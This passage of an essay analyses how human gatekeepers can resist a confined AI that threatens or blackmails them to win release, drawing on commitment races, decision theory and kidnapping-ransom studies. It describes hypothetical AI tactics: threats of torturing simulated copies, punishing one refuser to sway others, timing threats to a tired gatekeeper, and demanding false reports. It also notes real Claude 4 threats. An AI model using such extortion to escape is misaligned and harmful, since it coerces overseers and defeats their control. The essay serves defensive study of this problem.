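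Kokotajlo argues that an agent that thinks for longer before committing itself may learn of somebody else's commitment and have to submit to it. He also expects AIs to commit themselves more easily than people do, since they can alter their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

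A human gatekeeper seems badly placed in such a race, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. The gatekeeper's commitments can influence an AI that can read her intentions. But if she can't read the AI's intentions, she can't tell its real commitments from bluffs, so they don't influence her. The AI gains by committing first only if it can prove to her that it has done so.

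In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked why anyone would check such a proof of an opponent's precommitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't precommit. Someone answered that the AI might already have bound itself to carry out the threat against anyone who refused to inspect its code. Dai said he would inspect the code if he believed that, but asked how he would come to believe it instead of the opposite. A gatekeeper who has not looked at the code has only the AI's word that not looking is dangerous, and an AI that had made no commitment would say the same.

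Dai's question gives the gatekeeper a good reason not to look, but an AI that really has bound itself to punish refusal will punish her whether or not she knew. Refusing guarantees only that the AI doesn't get what it wants. She has to hope that few AIs would make such a commitment. There is some reason to think few would, because an AI that binds itself to threaten everyone does well where most people give in, but would soon be erased where gatekeepers refuse and reset.

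Nobody has a general solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster. Dai has said that he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress.

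### When the AI or the gatekeeper misjudges her

An AI that has made no commitment may still threaten a gatekeeper who would refuse, because it expects her to behave like most people. It may also make threats without calculating whether they will work. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the Claude 4 models made threats because their situation resembled the opening of a dramatic story. A gatekeeper's record of refusing may have no effect on a model that makes threats for this reason.

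The gatekeeper can try to prevent mistakes by announcing her policy, but people who would give in have just as much reason to say they would refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests making the announcement public, so that breaking it would damage her credibility. This gives the AI more reason to believe her and gives her more reason to keep her word. But if she gives in anyway, she also loses credibility that she would have kept had she not made the announcement public.

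She may also be wrong about whether she will keep refusing. Yudkowsky's first two opponents both released him, although they only had to keep saying no. A person can't rewrite her own mind to make refusal automatic, and how she feels when she adopts the policy is a poor guide to how she will feel when she reads a description of her own torture.

Governments also break such policies. The United States announced in 1973 that it would make no concessions to terrorists holding hostages. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) recounts how the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s, expecting Iran to use its influence to free Americans held in Lebanon. The kidnappers released some hostages as the arms arrived, but they also seized more people, which gave them more hostages to trade. The sales became public in late 1986, and anyone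 who threatened the United States after that had reason to doubt its stated policy.

### Threats to a whole group

A gatekeeper who is genuinely committed to refusing, and is well known for it, may still receive threats if the AI's real aim is to influence other people. *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of American prosecutors, who threaten defendants with long lists of charges so that most will plead guilty to something less serious and avoid a trial. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally have to prosecute someone who refuses and seek an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never accept such a deal is not safe, because she has made herself a candidate for one of those trials.

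If all the defendants followed UDT, they would all refuse, and the prosecutors would have no reason to threaten them. If everyone could read everyone else's mind, punishing committed refusers would also be pointless, because weaker defendants would know that their own case was different. The essay concludes that because neither condition holds, even a perfect follower of UDT must apparently give in sometimes.

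Readers replied that refusers could protect themselves by showing that they differed from other people. But the prosecutor would have to show everyone else that he could tell the difference. Otherwise, letting one refuser off would encourage others to imitate her. Another reader doubted that such signals would help, because a typical prosecutor might follow a fixed script and punish anyone who doesn't plead guilty.

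An AI that talks to 100 gatekeepers, any of whom could release it, has a similar reason to make an example of one who refuses. Suppose none of them would give in now, but punishing one refuser would give each of the other 99 a 0.1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one gives in would rise to about 9%, which is worth about 9 units to an AI that values freedom at 100. If the AI loses 1 unit by carrying out the punishment, it still gains about 8 overall. It could do this while confined, by revealing a secret or torturing copies, but the other gatekeepers would have to hear about the punishment and believe it had happened.

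Gatekeepers have one advantage over defendants because they share an employer, which can select them, train them together and decide what the AI learns about each of them. But they are more vulnerable to one another's weakness, because a single gatekeeper who gives in frees the AI even if all the others refuse, while a defendant who pleads guilty does not send the others to prison. If each of 100 gatekeepers independently has a 1% chance of giving in, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

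### Telling threats from trades

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it obvious that one should ignore threats but accept trades that benefit both sides, but was not sure how to derive this rule. To apply it, a gatekeeper must be able to tell threats from trades.

Armstrong later tried to define blackmail. In his account, the blackmailer commits to carrying out some act unless the victim does as he asks. The act is against the blackmailer's interest, and he would not perform it if he knew that the victim would never comply. The victim would also prefer that he had not made the commitment. Armstrong noticed that hard bargaining fits the same description. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a vase but commits to rejecting anything below $90 because he knows that the buyer would pay $100. Rejecting $50 is against his interest, and the buyer wishes that the seller had not made the commitment,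 but few people would call this blackmail.

The baseline separates the two cases only if we know what the baseline is. If the buyer would otherwise have had no vase, the seller is making an offer, but if the seller would otherwise have sold it for $50, he has made the buyer worse off. The same difficulty arises when an AI that normally designs vaccines announces that it will stop unless the gatekeeper releases it. The gatekeeper expected it to keep working, so to her this is a threat. The AI may say that it never owed anyone the work and is offering to sell it. Striking firefighters and their city can likewise accuse each other of endangering the public.

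One way to find the baseline is to ask what the AI would have done if it had believed the gatekeeper could not respond to incentives. If it would have left her secret alone, threatening to reveal it is blackmail, while offering her a vaccine it would not otherwise have designed is a trade.

This test also applies when the harm has already begun. Suppose an AI creates a billion conscious beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop for good in return for something it wants. The gatekeeper should refuse if the AI began the torture to put pressure on her, because a policy of refusing would have given it no reason to start. But if the AI tortures them because it enjoys doing so, it would have started whatever her policy was. Accepting the offer would then end the torture, so under this rule she should accept.

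The exception for cruelty creates a loophole. An AI that knows about the rule could alter itself to enjoy torture, so that its demand would pass for an offer. The gatekeeper could reply that the AI altered itself only because it expected her to give in, but she would need to know its history, most of which she would have to learn from the AI. She might also mistake a sincere offer for a threat and leave a billion beings to suffer.

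With a confined AI, she can often avoid the question. If the torture takes place on a computer she controls, she can stop it by switching the computer off. If the AI demands release in return for stopping, accepting is a bad choice even if the offer is sincere, because the AI could torture far more beings once it was free.

In less extreme cases, she can ask what rewarding the AI would encourage. An AI that expects a reward for vaccines has a reason to design more of them, which is good for her, but one that expects a reward for silence has a reason to look for more secrets. She doesn't need to know the AI's motives to ask this, though she still has to judge which kind of case she is facing.

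A commitment to refuse can also be too broad. "If you connect me to that system, it will fail and people will die" may be an honest warning. A gatekeeper who resets the AI whenever it mentions a disaster gives it a reason to keep quiet about real dangers.

### Refusing most of the time

Because an AI can make mistakes, some people have looked for policies that discourage threats without making the victim refuse every one. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested following UDT but keeping a one in 10,000 chance of deciding more conventionally. Yudkowsky has proposed something similar for people who disagree about how to divide a gain. If you think $10 should be split equally and somebody offers you $4, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person's expected share is then just under $5, so they gain nothing by offering you less than half, but you still reach a deal most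 of the time.

The same idea works for threats. In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice threatens to spend $500 destroying Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. Assume she always carries out her threat if he refuses. If he refuses with probability *x*, she expects to gain 1,000(1 − *x*) − 500*x*, which is negative when *x* is above two-thirds. Bob can therefore deter her by refusing 70% of the time. If she threatens him by mistake, he expects to lose 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $7,300, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

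In another version, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If he is certain to press it after she carries out her threat, a refusal costs her $2,500 in total. He then needs to refuse only slightly more than 29% of the time.

A gatekeeper benefits much less from this sort of policy, because the AI wants its freedom so much more than Alice wants $1,000. With the figures used earlier, the gatekeeper's chance of giving in has to be below 10%, even if she erases the AI whenever she refuses. Suppose she sets it at 5%, and the AI mistakenly threatens to torture a million copies. If release is a loss of 100,000 units and the torture a loss of 1,000,000, as before, her expected loss is 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 955,000 units. That is only 4.5% less than if she always refused, and she has to accept a one in twenty chance of releasing a dangerous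 AI every time one threatens her.

She would also have to randomise in a way the AI could not predict. If it knew how her coin would land, it would threaten her only when she was going to give in.

### A gatekeeper who cannot comply

Schelling's work on bargaining contains a simpler defence, which is to be unable to comply. This requires neither bravery nor a good decision theory. A robber who knows that a time lock will keep a safe shut until morning gains nothing by threatening the bank clerk to open it.

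A gatekeeper who cannot release the AI alone is partly in this position. Suppose she would give in to a threat with probability 0.3. If she can release the AI by herself, the threat is well worth making, because the AI needs only a 0.1 chance of success. If a second person with the same probability must also agree, and the two decide independently, the chance falls to 0.09 and the AI does better to wait. With three people, it falls to 0.027.

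Requiring several people's consent may also make each of them less willing to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that when someone threatens a group, a person who complies may suffer anyway because others did not. Group members may also be tempted to refuse and hope that others comply. A gatekeeper who agrees to release the AI and is then outvoted gains nothing, unless the AI spares those who tried.

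However, the decisions may not be independent. A threat that frightens one person is likely to frighten another, and a frightened colleague may persuade the rest. The AI might also stop asking the gatekeeper for release and demand something she can provide alone, such as an argument on its behalf or a false report of its behavior. Her inability to release it alone would not protect her from those demands.

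Being unable to release the AI also protects the gatekeeper only if the AI knows she can't. If it wrongly believes she can, and has bound itself to punish refusals, she will be punished for something she couldn't avoid. An AI that learns its gatekeeper is powerless may instead look for a way to threaten whoever can release it. Guerrillas in Argentina made a similar shift in the 1970s. According to Jenkins, the government took a hard line against their kidnappings, so they began making demands on companies instead, and the ransoms they demanded rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

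The same defence works against the simulation threat. If the original gatekeeper can't release the AI, it gains nothing by frightening her or her copies.

### Whether refusing ransom deters kidnappers

The largest body of evidence on refusal policies comes from kidnappings. Some governments refuse to pay ransom or release prisoners, while others are widely believed to pay, so researchers can compare what happens to the citizens of each group.

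Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, concluded that concessions lead to more kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often each gave in, and used a statistical model that lets the rate of kidnapping shift at dates estimated from the data. Concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

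Jenkins, an adviser at the American research organisation RAND, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won concessions:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even in the later period, kidnappers of Americans and Britons won something in about a tenth of cases, sometimes perhaps from another government. The study therefore compares countries whose citizens' kidnappers usually got nothing with countries whose citizens' kidnappers got something slightly more often. It can't show what would happen if a country never gave in.

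The think tank New America reached a different conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). It used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. These totals are weak evidence about deterrence because they don't allow for how many people from each country were in dangerous places or how much the kidnappers hated their governments.

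The same database gives clearer evidence of how refusal may harm people already captured. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Kidnappers murdered 90 hostages, 41 of them American. Hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference. France's experience suggests that policy also matters, since 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in the database came after the government began moving towards a harder line in 2010. However, some of those deaths were connected with rescue attempts, and France still sometimes paid ransoms.

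Jenkins also doubts that the American policy has deterred many kidnappers. He counts 356 Americans taken between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year, which is too few to show a clear effect. Kidnappers may not have heard of the policy or may not believe it. Many may not care, because a criminal gang can get money from the victim's family and a terrorist group gets publicity whether or not anyone pays. Jenkins still thinks governments have other reasons to refuse, such as keeping money from terrorists.

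These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jenkins cites work by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton suggesting that jihadists often seize whoever is available, regardless of nationality. If so, a ransom paid by one country could encourage kidnappings of people from every country. Brandt and colleagues could then be right that concessions lead to more kidnappings, even though New America found no advantage for citizens of countries that refuse. A country's refusal would help protect people of every nationality, while the harm would fall on its own hostages. But this would not fully reconcile the studies, because Brandt and colleagues argue that American and British policy prevented kidnappings of those countries' own citizens.

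### How far this carries over to an AI that predicts its victims

An AI that can predict its gatekeeper differs from a kidnapper in ways that mostly strengthen the case for refusing. It would know her policy and whether she meant it. An AI that wants only to get out would also gain less from publicity. The most common explanations for why refusal fails to deter kidnappers would therefore apply less to the AI.

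But such an AI would also be much better at finding exceptions. A kidnapper who hears that a government gives in a tenth of the time has to guess which cases those will be, so a policy that the government usually follows can still discourage some kidnappings. An AI that predicts accurately could wait until the gatekeeper was tired, had a sick child, or was about to give in for some other reason, and her policy of refusing would not deter it then.

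Giving in once also has different consequences for a gatekeeper than for a government. A government that pays one ransom can still refuse the next, and the studies measure how many more kidnappings follow. A gatekeeper who gives in may have released a dangerous AI for good. That danger is reason enough to refuse most threats, even if refusing deters nobody.

No kidnapper has ever been able to read a government's intentions reliably, so these studies can't test the claim that a perfect predictor would not threaten someone committed to refusing. They are more informative about an AI that can predict its gatekeeper only roughly, as is true of any present system. Such an AI might make a threat to see what happens, and the gatekeeper would then be in the position of a hostage whose government does not pay ransoms.

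Jenkins found that kidnappings fell most where the authorities caught kidnappers and broke up their groups. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the prominence of religious fundamentalists. But a group that no longer exists can't kidnap anyone, even if its fate doesn't deter others. Resetting an AI that makes threats has the same advantage over merely refusing it, because that AI can't make another threat even if the next AI is not deterred.
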